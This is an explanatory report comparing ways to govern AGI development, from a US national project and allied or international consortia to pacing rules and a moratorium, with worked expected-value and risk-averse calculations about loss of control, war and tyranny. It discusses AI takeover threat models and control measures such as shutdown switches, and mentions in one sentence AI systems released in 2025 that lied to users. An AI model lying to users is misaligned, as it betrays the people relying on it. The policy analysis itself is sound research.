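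Their best guess is that centralizing is probably net bad, mainly because it would concentrate power. They expect it to do little to prevent an AI takeover, because China would race harder and the government could probably regulate American companies well enough without merging them. They stress that they are very uncertain, but they think anyone confident that centralizing would be good should be less confident.

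This judgment depends on several assumptions that may be wrong. Davidson and Hadshar put the chance of doom from misaligned AI below 10%, and say that a much higher chance might outweigh the danger from concentrated power. They may also be too hopeful about regulation, or China may lack the chips to speed up. They think getting a good version of either arrangement matters more than choosing between one project and several.

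### The replies

Some readers, including the AI safety researcher John Wentworth, thought Davidson and Hadshar had missed the main effect of centralizing, which would be to slow AI down. In the discussion under the article, a supporter of this view said that many fusion research groups were learning quickly in the 1960s, but progress became very slow after most of the money went to one design. Another reader replied that fusion had to wait for better magnets and electronics, so the difficulty may have led to centralization rather than the reverse.

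The Manhattan Project is a poor counterexample because almost nobody in the West was working on a bomb before it. Several well-funded companies are already developing AI, and one reader argued that a single project would probably be managed worse than the best of them.

Davidson and Hadshar counted slowness as a drawback because it might reduce the lead over China. For someone who mainly fears loss of control, slowness could be the best reason to centralize. But the delay helps only if China doesn't catch up in the meantime, and in the last row of the table it nearly does.

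Another critic used hypothetical numbers to show how several projects might be less secure than one. If a single project had a 50% chance of having its weights stolen, three projects might each have a 33% chance, since the thieves would have to divide their efforts. The chance of at least one theft would then be 70%. Three projects would be as secure as one only if each had about a 21% chance. This assumes that the thefts are independent and that losing any one project's weights would be equally bad. The authors replied that the government could probably protect two to five projects to a high standard, and that security needs to be good enough, not the best possible.

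The same critic preferred one project because a single misaligned AI could cause a catastrophe. The reply was that one responsible laboratory could share a solution to alignment or produce convincing evidence of danger. The critic doubted that companies would give valuable secrets to competitors. After several companies released AI systems in 2025 that blatantly lied to users, both sides became less hopeful that customers would punish unsafe products. The article's defender also wrote that two projects were probably better than either one or six.

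Others pointed out that a single project would be easier to stop, because fewer people would have to agree. This is an advantage if the people in charge are cautious, but one reader expected a project under President Trump to be given to someone who neither understood nor cared about the danger.

### Whether centralization is inevitable

Aschenbrenner's main claim is that a government project will happen whether or not anyone approves. If he is right, it makes more sense to improve the project than to oppose it. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach checked Aschenbrenner's predictions in May 2026. Most of the predictions about technology were holding up, but the laboratories had not merged, Congress had not provided the trillions he predicted, and no coalition of democracies had formed. This is evidence against his claim but doesn't refute it, because some of his deadlines run to 2028.

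Davidson and Hadshar also doubt that rising costs will leave only one developer. If selling AGI brings in more than twice what it costs to build, two projects can split the revenue and both make money. Government involvement doesn't require a merger either, since the government can work through contracts and regulation. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* similarly argues that governments can keep their military uses of AI secret without controlling the whole industry.

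Davidson and Hadshar suggest requiring the leading project to sell cheap access to AI nearly as good as its best, to stop it from dominating everyone else. It could also be required to sell competitors the weights of systems trained with a tenth as much effective compute as its best one. Both rules would preserve several centers of power, but they would also keep rivals close behind, giving them a reason to race.

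### A partnership with allies

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge proposes a US-led partnership of governments and companies that would include Canada, Australia, and democratic allies in Europe and East Asia. One model is the F-35 fighter program, in which allies share the costs and receive different levels of access. The partnership would start with a pilot and grow if that succeeded. Chipmakers could eventually sell the newest chips only to the partnership, and this would draw in other Western projects without a ban.

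Belfield ranks the partnership above private companies and a national project on legitimacy, safety, peacefulness and resistance to misuse. He ranks it below a national project on security and last on feasibility. The ranks only put the options in order, so they don't show how much safer the partnership would be.

The United States would probably make the decisions after consulting its partners. The partners' main check would be to leave, and they could withhold important supplies if they did. The Netherlands makes the machines that print advanced chips, for example, and Taiwan makes most of the chips. But this threat is strongest while the partnership still needs those supplies. Belfield would put the data centers in the United States under American guard, so an ally that left after they were built could do little to restrain what happened inside.

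Several governments would find it harder than one to plan a surprise attack in secret, and Belfield thinks this would reassure China. But he rules out Chinese membership because of the danger of theft, and the partnership would keep its lead partly by denying China advanced chips. The partnership would therefore remove rivalry among the allies but leave the rivalry with China, which Katzke and Futerman think could provoke an attack.

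### Forethought's Intelsat plan

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a more formal alliance modeled on Intelsat, the international organization that built the first global satellite communications network. Its nine founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would agree not to train the most advanced AI outside the project without its permission. Other countries and large companies could join later. The plan leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join.

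Votes would depend on how much of the project each country owned:

| Owner | Share | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The other eight founders together | 15% | Yes |
| All countries in good standing | 10% | Yes, if votes follow ownership |
| Later buyers | Up to 23% | Countries only |

A country is in good standing if it doesn't train the most advanced AI without permission and doesn't attack members. It would receive a share of the profits, cheap access to some of the AI and a promise that nobody would use AI to violate its sovereignty.

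Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as which company builds the AI, what values it should have and when to release it, need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The United States would therefore have to persuade at least five of the other eight founders.

Without the founders' agreement, the United States could reach two-thirds alone if the project counted only shares that carry votes. Company shares carry no votes, so if companies bought the whole 23%, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5%. It would have the same share at the start, before anyone had bought in. The draft treaty attached to the plan requires two-thirds of the votes but omits the founders' agreement, so the United States might be able to make every major decision by itself, including amending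 the treaty.

Even with the founders' agreement, the other countries could block the United States but not overrule it, because they would have at most 48% of the votes. The list of major decisions covers releasing an AI but not starting a training run, so the United States would set the pace day to day, within a safety policy that needed two-thirds of the votes. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) says this is intentional, because giving other countries a say in only a few decisions makes the plan more acceptable to the United States and less bureaucratic.

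The plan also includes physical checks. Only half the data centers would be in the United States, and every founder's leaders would have access to switches to shut them down. If technically possible, each founder would hold part of the AI's encrypted weights, and nobody could use them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed.

Letting any one founder use the shutdown switches alone would create the problem that Bostrom and colleagues found with unilateral action. If each of the nine founders independently had a 5% chance each year of shutting the project down, by mistake or to extort a concession, there would be a 37% chance each year that at least one did. Requiring two-thirds of the founders to agree would reduce this danger, but it would make the switches slower to use in an emergency.

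Forethought wants the treaty to expire five years after AGI or in 2045, whichever comes first, so that the founders don't permanently decide how the world is governed. But a country that had gained overwhelming power by then could dictate the next treaty, for the reason Fearon gave about promises between unequal states.

The plan does more than a national project to prevent an American dictatorship, but it doesn't remove the race with China unless China joins or accepts the benefits of good standing. Forethought also wants the project to fund training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. These runs would bring AGI sooner but give the project a lead it could use to slow down later. This strategy fails if China responds by speeding up. Forethought calls the plan tentative and expects many details to be wrong.

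### One laboratory for the world

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) goes furthest in removing rivals. MAGIC would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI. The United States and China could lead the effort, any country could join, and all members would share the benefits. It would start with systems no more capable than existing ones, and move on only after proving them safe. *Taking control* (2023) combines MAGIC with a worldwide limit on computing power so that its researchers wouldn't have to race.

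Members would enforce the ban through cloud companies and control over advanced chips. Hausenloy and colleagues suggested limiting training runs outside MAGIC to 10²⁴ calculations, about a twentieth of what Belfield says went into GPT-4. The limit would have to fall as algorithms improved. If the computing needed for a given ability halved every year, a run at the limit in ten years would be as powerful as a run about a thousand times larger today.

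If nobody cheated, MAGIC would end both corporate and national races, which an alliance without China could not do. But Hausenloy and colleagues don't specify how members would vote or who could dismiss the laboratory's leaders, and they leave political feasibility aside. Staff would work in secret and could go to prison for revealing classified information, which would make abuses harder to expose. A member government could also use what its scientists learned to start a hidden project.

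MAGIC would still have to solve alignment, and Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that a single center might make slower progress on safety than many competing groups. They suggest fewer than ten coordinated laboratories as a compromise. Each could pursue its own ideas, but a larger network would be harder to secure.

### Limits for separate developers

In Gan's model, three companies under a common rule were about as safe as a lone laboratory, so merging developers may be unnecessary. In August and September 2026, the AI Futures Project and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed ways to pace AI development while keeping developers separate. A pacing rule that covered American companies but not Chinese ones would leave the race with China in place, as a national project would, but it wouldn't concentrate power in the same way.

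OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed in November 2026 that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that a laboratory would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. OpenAI suggested measuring ability by how well an AI predicts text. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan objected in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that this measure misses much of what makes AI capable and is easy to game. If a company could game the measure to hide how capable its AI was, rivals would have little reason to hold back.

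The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies had agreed to create internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. Auditors may catch a careless company, but a company that passes its audit can still race. The accord addresses the erosion of safety more directly than speed, and it leaves each company in control of its own AI.

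### When countries would choose to stop

Under a moratorium, nobody would build superintelligence until it was safe. Critics say that any country that stopped would lose to one that didn't. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a model of two countries to show when stopping would be in each country's own interest.

Each country either races, or it pauses to make its AI as safe as possible. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − W, and both countries lose C if they lose control of AI. W is the winner's advantage, so when W is 1, the loser gets nothing. If a racing country wins, its AI is safe with probability s, which Roussel and colleagues set at 85%. A country that pauses might still win later, and its AI is certain to be safe.

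If its rival pauses, a country does better by pausing too when

C ≥ W/(1−s) × (1 − e^(−B)) × P − 1

If its rival races, it does better by pausing when

C ≥ sW/(1−s) × (e^B − 1) × P − 1

P is the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice. B is the advantage gained by racing and equals (1−s)/σ, where σ measures uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence.

Suppose the rivals are equal, the winner takes everything and σ is 0.1. The two thresholds are then about 1.6 and 8.9. Between them, each country wants to pause only if it trusts the other enough:

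| Cost of losing control (C), where a safe win is worth 1 | Best choice for a self-interested country |
|---|---|
| 1 | Race, whatever the rival does |
| 2 | Pause if the rival is at least 79% likely to pause |
| 4 | Pause if the rival is at least 31% likely to pause |
| 9 | Pause, whatever the rival does |

A single Western project that increased the American lead would make the United States more willing to join a mutual pause and China less willing. If the lead gave the United States a 73% chance of winning when both countries made the same choice, it would join at a C of 0.4, but China wouldn't join until C reached 2.8. The lead that Davidson and Hadshar say could allow an American pause would therefore make a mutual pause harder to reach. Sharing the benefits would make it easier. If sharing lowered W from 1 to 0.7 for equal rivals, both would join at a C of 0.8 instead of 1.6.

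Roussel and colleagues think governments increasingly fear losing control of AI. They point to opinion polls, the international AI safety summits and President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety. But President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so the trend is mixed. Their model assumes that there are only two countries, that each chooses once and that a pause produces a perfectly safe AI. If researchers learned little during the pause, pausing would be less attractive.

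Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute favor a halt and want governments to build the means to enforce one before they need it. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), they rate the risks of loss of control, war and permanent authoritarian rule as high under an American national project. Under an international halt, they rate the first two as low and the third as medium. These ratings are their own judgments, and they already think superintelligence built soon would probably cause human extinction. Someone who expects alignment to be easy would see less benefit in a halt and more harm in delaying medical and economic progress.

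A moratorium could start with a short pause. Forethought has suggested that the United States stop frontier development for one month when AI passes agreed thresholds and use the time to negotiate treaties with other countries. A month would be long enough to begin negotiations but far shorter than the delay under Gan's common rule.

| Plan | Who would decide | Rivals that would remain | Main check on power | Whether anyone could undo it |
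|---|---|---|---|---|
| National project | The US government | China and other countries | Congress, courts and officials who refuse orders | Congress could end it while the project still obeyed the law |
| Allied partnership | The US government, after consulting allies | China | Allies could leave and withhold supplies | Harder once the allies had delivered the chips |
| Forethought's Intelsat plan | The United States, with five other founders for major decisions | China, unless it joined | Founders' votes, shutdown switches and divided weights | The treaty would expire, but the balance of power might have changed |
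| MAGIC | Member states, with voting rules still to be written | None, if nobody cheated | Oversight by member governments | Members could leave and restart their own projects |
| White House Accord | Each company | All companies and countries | Outside auditors | Any company could stop complying |
| OpenAI's proposed limits | The laboratories that agreed to them | All companies and countries | Proof of safeguards before passing each limit | Any laboratory could abandon them |
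| Moratorium | The governments that agreed to it | All, but none could build superintelligence | Inspections by rival governments | Any government could resume development |

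## Work the comparison through with numbers

Four arrangements cover most of the dispute: separate labs that race, the same labs under a common rule, a national project with a foreign rival, and an international project with no rival. A catastrophe is worth 0 and the best feasible future is worth 1. Here are the inputs for each:

| Arrangement | Loss of control | Catastrophic war | Chance of survival | Value of the future after survival |
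|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing labs | 25% | 5% | 71.3% | 0.6 |
| Labs under a common rule | 4% | 5% | 91.2% | 0.6 |
| National project | 15% | 10% | 76.5% | 0.9, 0.3 or 0, with odds of 50%, 40% and 10% |
| International project | 4% | 2% | 94.1% | 0.8, 0.5 or 0, with odds of 50%, 45% and 5% |

These figures are invented, except the 25% for racing labs and the 4% for labs under a common rule, which follow Gan's less dangerous case, though even these are only illustrative. Gan chose 25% because the forecasting group Samotsvety estimated in 2022 that misaligned AI had that chance of taking over by 2100, and Gan considers it cautious for a race at full speed.

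The labs reliably produce a value of 0.6 because the aims of many independent controllers average out. A single project could do better or much worse. The international project has a narrower range because several governments would have to agree on its aims. For both projects, 0 stands for a tyranny as bad as extinction.

### The calculation

The national project survives if it avoids both dangers, so its chance of survival is 0.85 × 0.90, or 0.765. If it survives, its future is worth 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3, or 0.57, on average. Its expected value is therefore 0.765 × 0.57, or about 0.44.

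For square-root utility, we take the square root of each value before averaging. The average is 0.5 × √0.9 + 0.4 × √0.3, or 0.693, and multiplying by 0.765 gives 0.53.

Under Buchak's rule with r(p) = p², we square the chance of reaching each level of value, multiply it by the gain over the level below, and add the results. The national project has a 68.9% chance of a future worth at least 0.3 and a 38.3% chance of one worth 0.9. Its score is 0.689² × 0.3 + 0.383² × 0.6, or 0.23.

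The labs have only one outcome above 0, so their scores are simpler. For racing labs, the expected value is 0.7125 × 0.6, the expected utility is 0.7125 × √0.6, and the Buchak score is 0.7125² × 0.6. The same steps for all four arrangements give these results:

| Arrangement | Expected value | Square-root utility | Buchak's rule, r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing labs | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Labs under a common rule | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
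| National project | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| International project | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.47 |

The scores are comparable only within a column, because each rule uses its own scale.

### Why the order changes

The national project has a higher expected value than racing labs, but racing labs rank higher under both cautious rules. The international project ranks first on expected value and square-root utility, but the common rule ranks first under Buchak's rule.

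To see why, suppose humanity has survived and we ask what guaranteed future each chooser would accept in place of the project's uncertain one:

| Arrangement | Expected value | Square-root utility | Buchak's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labs, racing or not | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| National project | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| International project | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.53 |

The national project's survival chance is about 5 percentage points higher than the racing labs'. That is just enough to make up for a future worth 0.57 instead of 0.60, but not for one that a cautious person values at 0.48 or 0.39.

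The international project's survival chance is about 3 percentage points higher than that of labs under a common rule. That is enough to offset the gap between 0.59 and 0.60 under square-root utility, but not the gap between 0.53 and 0.60 under Buchak's rule.

We can also use Pettigrew's risk function, pᵏ, to calculate how cautious a person has to be for the order to change. Racing labs overtake the national project when k is about 1.06, meaning the person would accept 48 units for certain instead of a coin toss for 100 or nothing. The common rule overtakes the international project when k is about 1.45, meaning the person would accept 37.

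So a person needs only slight caution to prefer racing labs to the national project, but moderate caution to prefer the common rule to the international project.

But anyone with a concave utility function, however mild, would rank both the common rule and the international project above racing labs and the national project. How cautious they are affects only the ranking within each of these two pairs.

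### Break-even points

With these inputs, racing labs have a 28.8% total chance of catastrophe. Racing is worse than the national project when that chance exceeds 27% under expected value, 32% under square-root utility and 38% under Buchak's rule. If the chance of war stays at 5%, the chance of losing control would have to exceed about 24%, 28% and 35%, respectively.

All three limits are close to the 25% in the table, and nobody can estimate the danger that precisely. A slightly higher or lower estimate of the risk that racing adds could reverse the choice between racing labs and the national project, even with the same attitude to risk.

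In Gan's main case, racing labs have a 75% chance of losing control, and their expected value falls to 0.14. The national project would then be better than racing labs under all three rules, unless its own chance of losing control were above about 67%. But Gan's common rule still lowers the danger to about 6% in that case. If the international project had the same 6% danger, its ranking against the common rule would not change under any of the three rules. Greater danger is therefore a much stronger reason to avoid racing than to avoid having several labs.

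Whether the common rule beats the international project depends on how good a world with many controllers would be. If that world were worth 0.65 instead of 0.6, the common rule would win under all three rules. At 0.55, it would lose under all three. Nobody can measure the value of the future to within 0.05, so the figures don't show which is better.

The assumed chances of catastrophic war may be too high, because even a nuclear war would probably not destroy most of the future's value. If each were a tenth as large, there would be less to gain from removing the last rival. Under square-root utility, the national project would then overtake racing labs, and the common rule would overtake the international project. The ranking under Buchak's rule would not change.

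### If tyranny is worse than extinction

Suppose the worst future under either project were worth −1, as bad as the best future is good. The national project's average after survival would fall from 0.57 to 0.47, and the international project's from 0.625 to 0.575:

| Arrangement | Expected value if tyranny is worth 0 | Expected value if tyranny is worth −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Racing labs | 0.43 | 0.43 |
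| Labs under a common rule | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| National project | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| International project | 0.59 | 0.54 |

The common rule now ranks first even without risk aversion, though only by 0.006. The national project falls behind racing labs once tyranny is worth less than about −0.11, while the international project stays ahead of the common rule until tyranny is worth less than about −0.87. Buchak's rule would penalize both projects further because it gives the worst outcomes extra weight.

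In the table, the labs have no chance of ending in a worldwide tyranny, which favors them. If the common rule had more than about a 0.4% chance of ending in one, the international project would lead again. Caplan's estimate for a world that keeps all its countries was lower, at 0.1%.

The invented 5% for the international project equals the overall chance of lasting world totalitarianism that Caplan gave on Econlib. If the project led to a single world government, his figure of 25% would apply, and the project's expected value would be 0.23, the lowest of the four. An international AI project need not become a world government, but its supporters have to explain what would prevent that.

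### If the controllers are alike

The labs get 0.6 for certain only if their controllers differ. Suppose instead that every controller in the two arrangements with several labs turned out the same way, with equal odds of a future worth 0.9 or 0.3. The average is still 0.6, so the expected values don't change, but the cautious scores fall:

| Arrangement | Square-root utility | Buchak's rule |
|---|---|---|
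| Racing labs | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| Labs under a common rule | 0.68 | 0.37 |
| National project | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| International project | 0.72 | 0.47 |

Racing labs and the national project are now practically tied, and the international project beats the common rule under all three decision rules. Under Buchak's rule, even a 14% chance that all the controllers turn out the same way is enough to put the international project ahead. The argument from caution for the common rule therefore depends heavily on real differences among the people and AIs in control.

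Current AI systems seem to differ less than people do. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares the answers of 106 language models, each asked 150,000 questions, with those of about 95,000 people in the World Values Survey. The models' values clustered tightly, mostly outside the range of any country. Of the 21 models described in detail, 11 varied less in their answers than the people of any single country did.

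The similarity may grow as AI improves. *Utility Engineering* (2025) found that larger models had more similar preferences, and suggested that the models learned these preferences from overlapping training data.

These findings concern AI systems, not the people who own them. Survey answers may also poorly predict what an AI would do with real power. Similar values could be good ones. Zhang and colleagues describe the shared values as idealized and positive, and attribute them to training that makes AI a stable and controllable tool. But if several controllers let similar AIs advise them or run their governments, the future might depend on one set of values even though no single person or company was in charge.

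### If an agreement collapses

The main table assumes that the common rule and the international project both work. Rendall and colleagues note that regulation can sometimes stop a race to the bottom, but that this is hard beyond a sovereign state's borders. Gan adds that a voluntary pledge to slow down would not hold, because each lab would gain by speeding up again.

Suppose each arrangement has a 70% chance of lasting. If the common rule fails, the labs race. If the international project fails, one country takes it over and faces a rival. The international project would then score 0.54 on expected value, against 0.51 for the common rule, and 0.663 against 0.660 under square-root utility. Under Buchak's rule, the common rule would score higher, 0.44 against 0.38. The order stays the same under all three methods.

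On expected value, a common rule is better than a national project if it has more than about a 7% chance of lasting, provided that a failed attempt leaves the race no worse than before. Under the two cautious decision rules, even the race that follows a failed attempt is better than the national project.

A partial measure could also help. In Gan's less dangerous case, if the prize no longer depended on finishing early but each lab still chose its own pace, the chance of losing control would fall from 25% to about 10%. The labs would then score about as well as under a common rule with a 70% chance of lasting.

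### Five common errors

Treating variance as risk is a mistake, but it is easy to miss here because ranking the options by variance gives the same order as Buchak's rule. The variances are 0.03 for the common rule, 0.06 for the international project, 0.07 for racing labs and 0.15 for the national project. But variance can fall when an option gets worse and rise when it gets better. If racing had a 92% chance of catastrophe, its variance would fall below the common rule's, and if the international project's best future were worth 1 instead of 0.8, its variance would nearly double.

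**Crediting a national project with ending all rivalry.** A plan makes this error when it uses a foreign rival to justify the project but leaves the rival out when estimating the project's dangers. If the national project had the international project's 4% chance of losing control and 2% chance of catastrophic war, its expected value would rise from 0.44 to 0.54. It would then beat racing labs under every rule, but it would not beat the common rule.

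The project can't assume that it will outrun its rival, either. Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence would give a country a decisive military advantage only if its abilities grew extremely fast, which is when the danger of losing control is highest. If a rapid breakthrough cut the chance of war from 10% to 5% but raised the chance of losing control from 15% to 25%, the project would have the same chance of survival as racing labs but a worse average future. A decisive advantage would also give the people controlling the project enormous power at home, so the chance of tyranny should rise too.

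**Comparing an ideal single project with an unregulated race.** The international project's expected value is 0.16 higher than the racing labs', but a common rule alone would provide three-quarters of that gain. Under Buchak's decision rule, the common rule alone would be better than the international project, because merging the labs then makes things worse. The opposite mistake is to compare a treaty that everyone obeys with a national project that becomes a dictatorship. Both comparisons assume that one plan works and the other fails.

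Counting companies, countries or voters doesn't measure how different they are, so it can lead us to treat similar controllers as independent. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that the number of companies supplying AI models may overstate how diverse those models are.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Averaging three equally good forecasts would remove two-thirds of the error variance if their errors were independent, but only about 15% with a correlation of 0.77. These are older models, and the study measured their forecasting errors, not their moral values. Spiro also found no clear evidence that human forecasters had picked up the models' errors, although the test could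 easily have missed a small effect.

**Leaving out the common rule.** Racing labs and a national project differ by less than 0.01 in expected value, and a little caution reverses their ranking. When a common rule is added as a third option, both look poor under every decision rule. *Against racing to AGI* notes that people often overlook this option because they assume a rival will certainly race. The paper argues that the rival's choice should not be treated as fixed, because cooperation and deterrence can influence it.

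Some agreements, such as the White House Accord, don't count as common rules. The accord sets no limit on speed, and in Gan's model it would leave the incentive to race unchanged. Entering it in the table as a common rule would give it a 4% chance of losing control, even though, on Gan's account, the labs would still be racing.
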